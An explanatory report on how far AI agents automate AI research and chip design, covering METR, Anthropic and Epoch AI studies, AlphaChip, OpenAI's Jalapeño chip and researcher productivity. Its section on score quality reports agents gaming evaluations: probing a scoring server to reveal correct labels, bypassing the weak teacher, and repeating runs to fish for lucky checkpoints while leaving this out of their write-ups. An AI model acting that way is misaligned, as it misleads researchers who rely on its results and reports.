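The older agents in the test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. Their code seemed faster only because training times vary slightly between runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the changes from the best models.

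On similar tasks, one test found a speed-up of 52 times and the other about 1%. The tests used different models, which explains part of the gap, but the starting code probably matters more. METR reasons that if agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, they will find those quickly and then stall, and a second run with the same agent will add little. A person and an agent working together may still get further than either would alone, but METR didn't test this.

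### Agents that design their own experiments

When AI speeds up code, the code's purpose is already set, but research on training methods also requires someone to decide what to try. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which AI agents made those decisions for a problem in AI safety. The problem is that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of it with two language models. The weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The aim is to get the strong model to perform well despite those mistakes.

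Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

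Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97%. The model was on public sale by the time Anthropic published the study. Each agent had its own workspace and a slightly different starting suggestion, and the agents shared code and findings on a forum. They could send their predictions to a server for scoring, with no limit on submissions.

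Some of the agents' methods were fairly simple. In one, an agent checked whether examples that the strong model treated as similar also had the same label. If they didn't, a label was probably wrong, so the agent trained only on the more consistent half of the data. This recovered 75% of the gap.

The comparison with people is uneven. The agents worked a combined 800 hours for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers were adjusting known ones. It's still striking that a week of automated work could nearly close the gap at that cost.

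The agents also benefited from human guidance on where to begin. When Wen and colleagues left out the different starting suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and did worse, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. But too much guidance also hurt their results, because a fixed sequence of steps made the agents rush into full experiments instead of testing ideas on a small scale first.

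The agents developed their methods on a dataset of judgements about chat responses, and those methods didn't always work on other datasets. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, but the second-best made results on programming worse.

In the test most relevant to the next model, Wen and colleagues used Anthropic's own training system to apply one of the agents' better methods to Claude Sonnet 4. The method had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, but it raised Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They tried only one method and suspect that they adapted it badly. But the agents' ideas had often relied on peculiarities of the small models and datasets, which a production system may not share.

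### Choosing the next step

Researchers spend much of their day on smaller decisions, such as which result to check first when a training run keeps crashing. Anthropic tested Claude models on such decisions using records of sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated a problem with Claude's help. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, gave the models the work up to that point, and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

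Anthropic compared models' choices with human choices in cases it had selected because the human's choice was poor, which favors the models. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, the margin of error on the second figure is about 8 percentage points either way, so Mythos Preview probably did better than the people in these cases.

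It also tried 127 moments at which the human had made a strong choice. There the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose both rates apply to Mythos Preview and every decision belongs to one of the two groups. If *w* is the share of decisions that people handle poorly, the model wins

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

of the time. This exceeds one half only if *w* is above about 68%. A research team that let the model make every decision would thus come out ahead only if its people were choosing badly more than two thirds of the time.

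A second opinion could be useful at a much lower rate than that, as long as the researcher can tell when to take it, but the results don't show whether researchers can. No one carried out the models' suggestions either, so the comparison depends on the judgement of a model from the same family as the models being tested.

### Where agents still fall short

Epoch AI gave agents the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that people had recently discovered. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced the technique. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

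Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the gain that the human technique produced. But it also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the two methods at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models were public, so the test doesn't measure what unreleased models can do. The public version of Fable 5 also has filters on frontier AI development, which may have hurt its performance.

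Newer models did better but still fell short. The paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so their task was closer to remembering a method than inventing one. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human technique. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several disappointing experiments. These models struggled to make even a known idea work, so a lack of ideas was only part of the difficulty.

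*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on whole research projects. The agent worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personalities that language models can take on, and the other was how to detect that the data in a table no longer resembles a model's training data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. Each paper's original authors then graded the results.

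They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashing machines and producing complete manuscripts. Most of the study's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors also thought the agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to their own.

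The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped the ideas too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half of their budget for model use. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. One of the human graders, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal could work.

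Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have favoured their own approach to the question. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same problems, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores describe what agents could do in mid-2026.

### Why the quality of the score matters

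Agents have done best when people set the goal in advance and a program could score each attempt quickly and reliably. AlphaEvolve, for example, can try thousands of versions of a kernel because each version's output is either right or wrong and its speed takes only moments to measure. The agents in Anthropic's safety project could train their small models in less than two hours and get a score immediately.

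A fixed goal isn't enough when each attempt takes a lot of computing. Epoch AI's agents had a number to improve, but they had to train a model to test each idea. If each training run had taken 50 hours of chip time, for instance, their allowance would have covered only 60 attempts. They were also competing with a method that experts had already refined.

Because so few real gains are available, an agent may look for high scores that come from random variation. If a useless method's score typically varies by one point between runs, the best of 20 identical runs will be almost two points above the average, which looks like progress. Both of Epoch AI's agents, Fable 5 and Sol, repeated near-identical runs in this way. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. Researchers who use such agents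 therefore have to check the results themselves.

Agents can also exploit a score more directly. In Anthropic's safety project, some changed a single answer, resubmitted their predictions and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others skipped the weak teacher and ran the programming answers to see whether they worked. Wen and colleagues disqualified these results but hadn't predicted any of the tricks. A faster search makes such loopholes more dangerous because it finds them sooner.

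Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no numerical score to improve. The AI reviewers might have served as a substitute, since they never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of the agents' own reviews. But both papers were poor, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. If they could, developers might use them to train better research agents, just as they use automatic tests to train better coding agents.

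How far agents can take AI research thus depends partly on how much of the work can be scored. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, come along only every few years, and that in between, researchers mostly make a model larger, see what breaks and fix it, which suits agents well. Kirgis and colleagues are less sure, and say that nobody knows how much of the work at frontier companies is of this kind. Even incremental work requires someone to decide which number is worth improving. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in safety research to shift from coming up with ideas to designing good tests.

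Some tests will remain slow however well people design them. METR points out that the value of a new pretraining method may become clear only after a developer spends millions of dollars training a large model with it. Developers try such methods on small models first, but any gain may disappear at full size, as it did when Anthropic applied its agents' method to Claude Sonnet 4.

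## How does AI help design chips, and when does the benefit arrive?

AI can make parts of a chip smaller, faster or less power-hungry, and software can check most of its proposals before anyone pays to manufacture them. Google has used AI-made layouts in its own AI chips since 2020, and OpenAI used language models to shrink circuits in the first chip it designed. The largest published gains are around 10% to 15% for individual circuits or units, so the gain for a whole chip is smaller. AI research benefits only after a company has manufactured, tested and installed the new chips, which takes a long time. OpenAI began using its models to help design its chip in early 2025 and planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026.

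### From an idea to a working chip

A modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, far too many for engineers to place by hand. Instead, engineers describe the chip in stages, each more detailed than the last, and software does much of the translation from one stage to the next. They often return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
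| Architecture | Engineers decide what the chip is for, how many computing units and how much memory it has, and how data moves between them |
| RTL | They describe the chip's logic in code, usually Verilog or SystemVerilog |
| Verification | They check that the code does what the architects intended |
| Synthesis | Software translates the code into *standard cells*, ready-made logic gates from the manufacturer's library |
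| Physical layout | Engineers and software decide where everything goes and route the wires |
| Tape-out | The company sends the finished design to the manufacturer |
| Manufacture | The factory makes the chips, and engineers test the first ones |

*RTL* stands for register-transfer level. *Registers* are small memories that store incoming numbers at each tick of the chip's clock, which ticks billions of times a second. Between ticks, the numbers pass through logic gates to the next register. The slowest path between registers limits the clock speed. If numbers take half a nanosecond to travel it, the clock can't tick more than 2 billion times a second. An engineer can split a slow calculation into two steps by putting extra registers in the middle. This allows a faster clock, but the registers take up space and each result arrives a tick later.

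Chip designers trade off power, performance and area, together known as *PPA*. Using less power saves electricity and produces less heat, and a smaller chip costs less to make. A single PPA percentage can be hard to interpret, because a circuit that uses 10% less power and one that takes up 10% less space are useful to different people.

The Chinese technology site 雷峰网, in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, illustrates the design choices with a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of numbers and adds up the results. A simple design adds the products one after another, so the last addition must wait for the 14 before it. A better design adds the products in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and finishes after four layers. Both designs perform 15 additions, but the slowest path is much shorter in the second. The engineer then chooses which layers to separate with registers, which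 affects how many bits the chip must store.

Synthesis software can simplify the gates between two registers, but it has much less freedom to change where the registers are or which calculations share hardware, because the RTL sets these. A person or an AI system that rewrites the RTL can change that structure and find savings that synthesis alone would miss.

### Why a wrong proposal costs little

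Engineers can't patch a manufactured circuit the way they patch a program, so a serious bug may require a new tape-out and months of waiting. Language models make frequent mistakes, so letting one rewrite a chip's circuits without a very reliable check would be reckless.

For many changes, *equivalence checking* is that check. It uses logic to prove that a new circuit behaves exactly like the old one. Suppose the old circuit computes

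(*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*)

which takes three gates. A model proposes

*a* AND (*b* OR *c*)

which takes two. There are only eight combinations of inputs, and the outputs match in all of them, so the smaller circuit can replace the larger one.

Testing every possible input quickly becomes impractical as circuits take larger inputs. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. An equivalence checker instead analyzes the structure of the two circuits and either proves that they always agree or finds an input for which they don't. A model can therefore make a hundred bad proposals and one good one, and the bad ones use only computing time. AlphaEvolve also relies on automatic checks to reject a model's bad proposals.

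The proof becomes harder when a proposal moves registers, because the timing of the output changes too. A multiplier that used to produce its result after two clock ticks may now produce it after one, but the surrounding circuits may still read it on the second tick. 雷峰网 describes a subtler failure, in which the removed register had also been holding data while the next circuit was busy. The new design passes every test in which data flows steadily, but overwrites a result the first time the next circuit pauses.

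Engineers handle such cases with *sequential* equivalence checking. They start both designs from the same reset state and check that every permitted series of inputs leads to acceptable behaviour at the outputs. On a large circuit, the checker may run out of time before it proves whether the designs are equivalent. Arithmetic with decimal fractions is also hard to check, because the chip rounds at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

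Equivalence checking also needs a trusted original circuit. If the old circuit has a bug, an equivalent new one has it too. If a model designs a processor from a written description, there may be no old circuit to compare it with, so engineers must fully verify the new design.

A correct circuit is not necessarily a better one. If two parts of a chip share one adder instead of having one each, the gate count falls, but data may have to travel further to reach it. The longer wires can add more delay and power use than removing the second adder saves. Engineers need the physical layout to tell whether a saving found during synthesis remains in the finished design.

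### AlphaChip and the placement of blocks

AlphaChip, Google's first well-known AI tool for chip design, works on physical layout. It decides where to put a chip's *macros*, the large blocks (mostly memories) that have to fit among millions of small standard cells. Poor placement leads to long wires, which slow the chip down and waste power.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the method to learning a board game. The system starts from an empty grid and places one block at a time. It gets no score until it has placed them all. Then it receives a single reward for the whole layout and adjusts its choices to earn more next time, which is *reinforcement learning*. The 2021 paper on the method, published in *Nature* by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues as *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, gives the reward as

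reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

where λ and γ are weights that set how much the second and third terms matter.

- **Wire length** is an estimate. For each group of connected points, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width to its height. Three points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) need a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so their estimated wire length is 7.
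- **Congestion** measures how many wires have to squeeze through the same part of the chip.
- **Density** measures how tightly the components are packed in each part of the grid.

A conventional program places the standard cells in groups before the layout is scored. The three terms in the score are estimates that stand in for the chip's real power and speed, which commercial software may need many hours to work out. AlphaChip has to score thousands of layouts, so it uses these estimates, which take much less time to compute and usually improve when the real power and speed do.

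Unlike older placement software, AlphaChip trains on blocks from earlier generations of chips before working on a new one. These blocks include memory controllers and the circuits that carry data between chips. AlphaChip represents a design as a network of connected components, so what it learns about one block can carry over to another with a similar pattern of connections. According to Google DeepMind, this lets it produce a layout in hours instead of the weeks or months that people need.

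Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in every generation of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the AI chip that trains and runs its Gemini models, since it published the method in 2020. By Trillium, the sixth generation, AlphaChip was designing more of the chip's blocks than before, and its layouts had shorter wires than those of Google's engineers by a larger margin. Google also used it for Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres, and the chip company MediaTek built its own extension of the method. Google DeepMind measured the improvement in wire length, which doesn't show how much faster a finished TPU became.

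Competitors could read about the method from the start, and Google later open-sourced the code, but it did not release a pre-trained version until September 2024. For about four years, Google could use a system already trained on TPU designs, while outsiders had to train their own.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that their method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area. Other engineers had trouble checking this because the main comparison used confidential TPU blocks.

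Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to test the method on publicly available designs. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they rebuilt the parts missing from Google's public code and compared the results with commercial software, human experts and *simulated annealing*, a much older technique. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent arrangement.

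Cheng, Kahng and colleagues found that Google's method generally did worse than simulated annealing and the commercial tool. It did better when its input included component positions that commercial software had already computed. Those positions, rather than reinforcement learning, may therefore account for much of the method's performance.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked for the design-software company Synopsys, went further in *The False Dawn* (2023). He argued that the *Nature* paper left out data and details needed to reproduce it, and that its method was slower and worse than existing alternatives. He relied mostly on other people's experiments, including those of the San Diego group and an unpublished critique from inside Google.

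Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected mainly that the San Diego group had given the system no practice on earlier chips, although learning from practice was the point of the method. They also objected that the group had used half as many graphics chips and about a twentieth as many of the programs that generate training experience, had stopped training before the results levelled off, and had tested the system on designs that used older manufacturing processes than the TPU. They wrote that they had repeated their own work without the starting positions and seen no loss of quality.

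The objection about practice is strong, because a test of an untrained system doesn't refute a claim about a trained one. But the San Diego group could hardly have reproduced the training, because Google hadn't released its TPU blocks or, at that time, a pre-trained model. Their result is still useful to a company without a large archive of similar designs, since such a company would be using AlphaChip in roughly the condition they tested.

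*Nature* added a note in 2023 warning readers that the paper's performance claims were in question, and Kahng retracted a favourable commentary he wrote for the journal in 2021. After a review, *Nature* let the paper stand, and in September 2024 it published an addendum with more detail about the method. The technical argument remains unsettled, and outsiders still can't repeat the comparison on TPU blocks.

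Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are fit for production. It is weaker evidence that they are better than layouts from the best conventional software, and if they aren't, Google's chips would have been about as good without AlphaChip. The claim that AlphaChip saves time may be safer, although commercial placement tools are also fast.

### AlphaEvolve and the TPU's arithmetic

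AlphaEvolve works at an earlier stage, on the RTL. Google DeepMind gave it the Verilog code for a heavily optimised circuit that the TPU uses to multiply matrices, and it proposed a version without some unnecessary bits. The product of two 8-bit numbers, for example, never needs more than 16 bits, since the largest is 255 × 255, or 65,025. If a circuit set aside 18 bits for the product, two would always be zero, and an engineer could remove those two and their gates without changing any answer.

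The change passed Google's verification and went into the design of an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind published no figure for the area or power it saved. It may have saved nothing in the finished chip, because the synthesis software independently found the same improvement at a later stage, according to the technical paper released with the May 2025 announcement. The case shows that a language model could make a correct change to a production circuit in 2025, but not that the change improved the TPU.

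As with Google's software gains, any head start came from the private tool and not from the Gemini models behind it, which were public.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it had also found better *cache replacement policies*, the rules for what to discard when a small, fast memory is full. This had previously taken months of concentrated human effort. Dean added that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that Google built it into the silicon of its next TPUs.

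This account suggests that AlphaEvolve had moved from one trial to routine use, but Google again gave no power, performance and area (PPA) figures for the circuit. By May 2026 businesses outside Google could use AlphaEvolve, so rival chip designers had access to a similar tool, but not to Google's circuits and tests.

### Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip

OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip with the chip company Broadcom for *inference*, meaning running a model after training. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (18 November 2026), OpenAI described how its models had improved the circuits that do most of the chip's arithmetic.

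The work began in early 2025. 雷峰网 reports that the model was o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released at the end of January 2025. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), reports that it was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Either model would have been public for all or nearly all of the work, so another chip company could have bought the same help.

The models worked on two kinds of unit. The *matrix unit* does the large multiplications that make up most of a language model's arithmetic, and the *vector unit* handles other operations on lists of numbers. The models tried different logic for the same calculation, moved work from one side of a register to the other, let several operations share hardware and cut the amount of data stored between steps. The results, as 凤凰网 reports them, were:

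| Circuit | Change in standard-cell area | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | about 15% smaller | one clock tick instead of two |
| One adder | about 15% smaller | two ticks, as before |
| Whole vector unit | about 13% smaller | not given |
| Whole matrix unit | about 10% smaller | not given |

The figures for the whole units are OpenAI's estimates of the combined effect of its models' changes. Engineers tested the manufactured chip and confirmed that the optimised circuits work, which is much stronger evidence than a simulation. But this test could not measure how much smaller the circuits are. For that, OpenAI had to compare them with the older versions, which existed only as designs.

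Much of a chip is memory, wiring and connections to other chips, so the saving for Jalapeño as a whole must be smaller. Suppose the matrix units take up 30% of a chip and the vector units 10%. These shares are invented, because OpenAI's can't be worked out from its figures. Then the saving is

0.10 × 30% + 0.13 × 10% = 4.3%

of the chip's area. A designer could use the space for more arithmetic. If each matrix unit shrinks by 10%, 10 units fit where 9 did before, which gives 11% more capacity for multiplication. OpenAI did something like this, and said that the smaller circuits let it fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule.

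More multiplication helps only when multiplication is the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) explains that reading a user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, whereas writing the reply depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. An 11% gain in arithmetic would therefore speed up reading the prompt much more than writing the reply.

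In August 2026, OpenAI published measurements of the finished Jalapeño chip running three openly available language models. At peak output, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems in the comparison, based on each chip's rated power, and it answered requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. These results also reflect every decision that OpenAI and Broadcom made about memory, networking and software, so they are very weak evidence of how much AI contributed. Circuit savings of 10% to 13% could explain only a small part of the lead.

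### Did AI make the design faster?

OpenAI (2026) also credits its models with speed, announcing in June that Jalapeño had gone from design to production in nine months, "accelerated by OpenAI's models". That is very fast for a new chip, although the figure depends on when the count starts. ServeTheHome (2026), reporting from the company's presentation at Hot Chips, gives nine months as the time from the first RTL to tape-out, which leaves out the earlier work on architecture. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to the middle of 2024 and counts about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out, which is still quick.

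Richard Ho leads OpenAI's hardware programme and earlier co-authored the AlphaChip paper at Google. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes him as saying that his team starts "hundreds" of agents to work on verification, area and *timing closure*, the adjustments that make every path fast enough for the clock. He also warned that the work is much less straightforward than writing software. Like kernels, these jobs suit AI because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

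Nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without AI. Other factors may also have helped: OpenAI could hire experienced engineers and design a chip for a narrower purpose than a general graphics chip, and Broadcom had long experience with custom chips. When the companies unveiled Jalapeño, Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* reported that it was unclear how extensively they had used AI. OpenAI's November figures give some detail about its use in the arithmetic circuits, but they don't show how much AI contributed to the nine-month timeline.

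### AMD's graphics chips

A first chip designed in a hurry probably has room for improvement. OpenAI's work with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors (GPUs), was a harder test because AMD's engineers had been improving the circuits for years. 雷峰网 notes that at this stage even another 1% or 2% improvement is usually expensive.

OpenAI's models rewrote the SystemVerilog code for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, including circuits for calculation, control and moving data. Synopsys tools then checked whether each change preserved the block's behaviour and estimated its power, performance and area (PPA). According to 凤凰网, the best designs improved PPA by up to 14%. OpenAI said the work took under five months and made progress that would normally take about a year, a speed-up of at least 2.4 times on this part of the design work.

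The 14% figure in Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, is the best result for particular blocks, though the headline could suggest that the whole GPU is 14% better. The figure combines power, performance and area (PPA), and OpenAI hasn't broken it down, so the improved block could be mostly smaller or mostly more efficient. The GPU as a whole will gain less, and how much it gains depends on how much of it the improved blocks make up.

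AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture (tape-out) and put others into the production files for later versions. It also confirmed single-digit percentage improvements to important blocks of its next flagship general-purpose processor. By November 2026, the GPU changes had reached tape-out at most, and OpenAI hadn't published any measurements from finished chips. Mistakes at tape-out are very expensive, so AMD must have been confident that the circuits were correct.

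The Chinese reports attribute the AMD work to OpenAI's models without saying which ones. The work may have involved an unreleased model, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The work also isn't purely internal use, because AMD will sell the chips to other AI developers. Better AMD chips will benefit OpenAI, which uses them, and any competitor that buys them.

### Tests on small processors

Production circuits are secret, so outsiders can't use them to compare models. OpenAI therefore also tested its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small processors whose RTL is public. One task was to make an existing processor faster. The other was to design a processor from a written specification and a template for its connections.

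A design scored zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. Otherwise, its score depended on the processor's estimated clock speed and how many instructions it completed per clock tick when running programs that the model hadn't seen. A redesign can improve one of these and worsen the other. For example, a processor that completes 0.5 instructions per tick at 400 million ticks a second completes 200 million instructions a second. A redesign that completes 0.8 per tick but runs at only 300 million ticks a second completes 240 million, so it's 20% faster despite its slower clock.

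OpenAI scored 9,881 runs. When improving existing code, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average score on both processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, with about 112,000 *tokens* (the word fragments models read and write) per run. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as the earlier GPT-6 Astra. All five models did better when they started from a specification. From a specification, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex, on a normalised scale.

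Designing a whole processor is easier than improving one, because a model that starts afresh can choose a structure that suits the test instead of working within every decision already in the old code. OpenAI also acknowledged that the new processors didn't need some features of the originals, such as extra instructions and the counters that record performance, so part of the higher score may have come from an easier job. The area limit was generous too, since a commercial designer would rarely accept a processor 16 times as large to make it faster.

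All of these results come from simulation and synthesis. OpenAI didn't manufacture the processors or lay out their wires to check timing. It tested successive models on identical tasks, and the results suggest that the newest is considerably better at RTL than its predecessor. OpenAI published the scores only days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, so it probably began the tests while the model was still internal. That would be early internal use, but to evaluate the model rather than to design a chip that will be built.

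OpenAI's next step is GPT-Synopsys, a model trained specifically for chip design, which it announced with Synopsys in October 2026. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) describes a model that will operate the design software itself. It would run a tool, read the report on timing or area, and use that to choose its next change. 雷峰网 thinks the difficulty will be knowing when to give up on an idea, because verification and layout can use a lot of expensive computing on designs that won't succeed.

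### How long a better design takes to matter

Jalapeño gives a rough idea of the delay. The tape-out date below is an estimate based on the 16 months that Shan and colleagues counted from mid-2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Design work begins |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI's models start work on the circuits |
| Around autumn 2025 | Tape-out |
| June 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom unveil the chip |
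| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes measurements |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to have begun deployment |

About 23 months separate the first AI-designed circuits from the first planned use in a data centre, with nine months from RTL to tape-out and about 14 from tape-out to deployment. If AI had halved the time from RTL to tape-out, the total would have fallen to 18.5 months, a speed-up of about 1.24 times. If AI had finished the design instantly, the chip would still have taken about 14 months to arrive. Amdahl's law applies here too, because faster design doesn't speed up manufacturing and testing.

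AI can help with some of the later work. A new chip is of little use without kernels written for it. OpenAI used its programming agent Codex with a model it calls GPT-Astra to write code for its Jalapeño chip. Within two months, three openly available language models that weren't in the original production plan were running well on the chip. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. OpenAI's August account gives no dates for this work, so it doesn't establish whether the team had Astra before the public did. Better programming can only partly speed up the remaining steps, which include checking that the factory can make reliable chips in quantity and preparing to run them at scale.

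A new design then has to spread through the company's *fleet*, all the chips it has in use, because, as Shulman noted, it helps only the chips made afterwards. Suppose a new chip is 10% better than the one it replaces. If a year's deliveries of the old chip would have supplied 30 of the fleet's 100 units of computing power, the same number of new chips would supply 33. The fleet's total would then be 103 units, a gain of 3%.

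Put generally,

gain for the fleet = improvement per chip × share of computing power from new chips

A software change that made every chip 10% more productive would add the full 10% as soon as the company installed it. The improved chip design adds 3% only by the end of the first year of deliveries. If the new chips arrive at a steady pace, the average gain during that year is only about 1.5%. The first delivery also takes nearly two years, so an engineer who improves a circuit today might see a 3% larger fleet in about three years.

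The benefit arrives sooner when a developer expands its computing power quickly. If a developer doubles its computing power in a year, new chips supply half of the total and the same improvement adds 5%. If it triples its computing power, they supply two thirds and the improvement adds 6.7%. AI companies have been expanding at roughly these rates, so a good chip can make up most of their computing power within a few years. Later generations of chips may also benefit from the improvement, as long as they keep the same circuit.

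More frequent designs also shorten the wait for improvements, because a change that misses one tape-out has to wait for the next, as some of the AMD changes are doing. Google introduced four new TPU systems in a single year, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). Some of these are variants within one generation, so Google starts designs from scratch less often than that, but each new chip is another chance to include an improvement. OpenAI is well into developing its second Jalapeño generation and has begun planning a third.

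How much a better chip helps AI research also depends on the kind of work it can do. Jalapeño isn't designed for training new models, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out, so OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers. The chip helps with the next model indirectly. It can run the agents that OpenAI's researchers use, and it could generate the many answers that reinforcement learning requires. It may also free other chips for training by taking over customers' requests, but research won't benefit from that extra capacity if OpenAI uses it to serve more customers.

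## How much more do researchers get done with internal AI?

AI makes researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI considerably more productive, though by less than the companies' most striking figures suggest. Those figures, for code volume and how long agents run, measure activity rather than *uplift*, which is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Outside estimates for Anthropic in spring 2026 range from about 1.5 to 3 times as much work per researcher, while the company's own staff guessed 4 times. Neither company has published a controlled measurement of uplift, which would require some researchers to work without AI.

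### Code and opinion at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, measured in lines. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated. Its leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

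The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who analysed the figures.

If each engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly everything. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are unlikely to write more code themselves than they did then, so Claude's true share is probably well above 80%.

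Anthropic says that the eightfold rise "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to pad their code. The figure also mixes released and unreleased models. The jump in early 2026 coincided with Mythos Preview becoming available inside the company, but engineers were also using publicly available Claude models.

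In March 2026, while Mythos Preview was still unreleased, Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much the model helped them. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and people often overestimate such gains. It still finds the overall picture plausible.

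Even if the fourfold estimate were exactly right, it wouldn't measure how much Anthropic gained from having the model before others did. The poll compared Mythos Preview with no AI, but a rival's engineers could already buy access to Claude Opus 4.6. If that model made them three times as productive, Anthropic's advantage would be 4/3, or about 1.3 times.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the poll's answer is far too high. Its author thinks that employees who have considered the question in reasonable detail put the gain closer to 1.5 times. This figure measures *serial* uplift, which treats AI's help as if it made each researcher faster at everything they do. The estimate is an outsider's impression of what insiders believe, so it is no more reliable than the poll.

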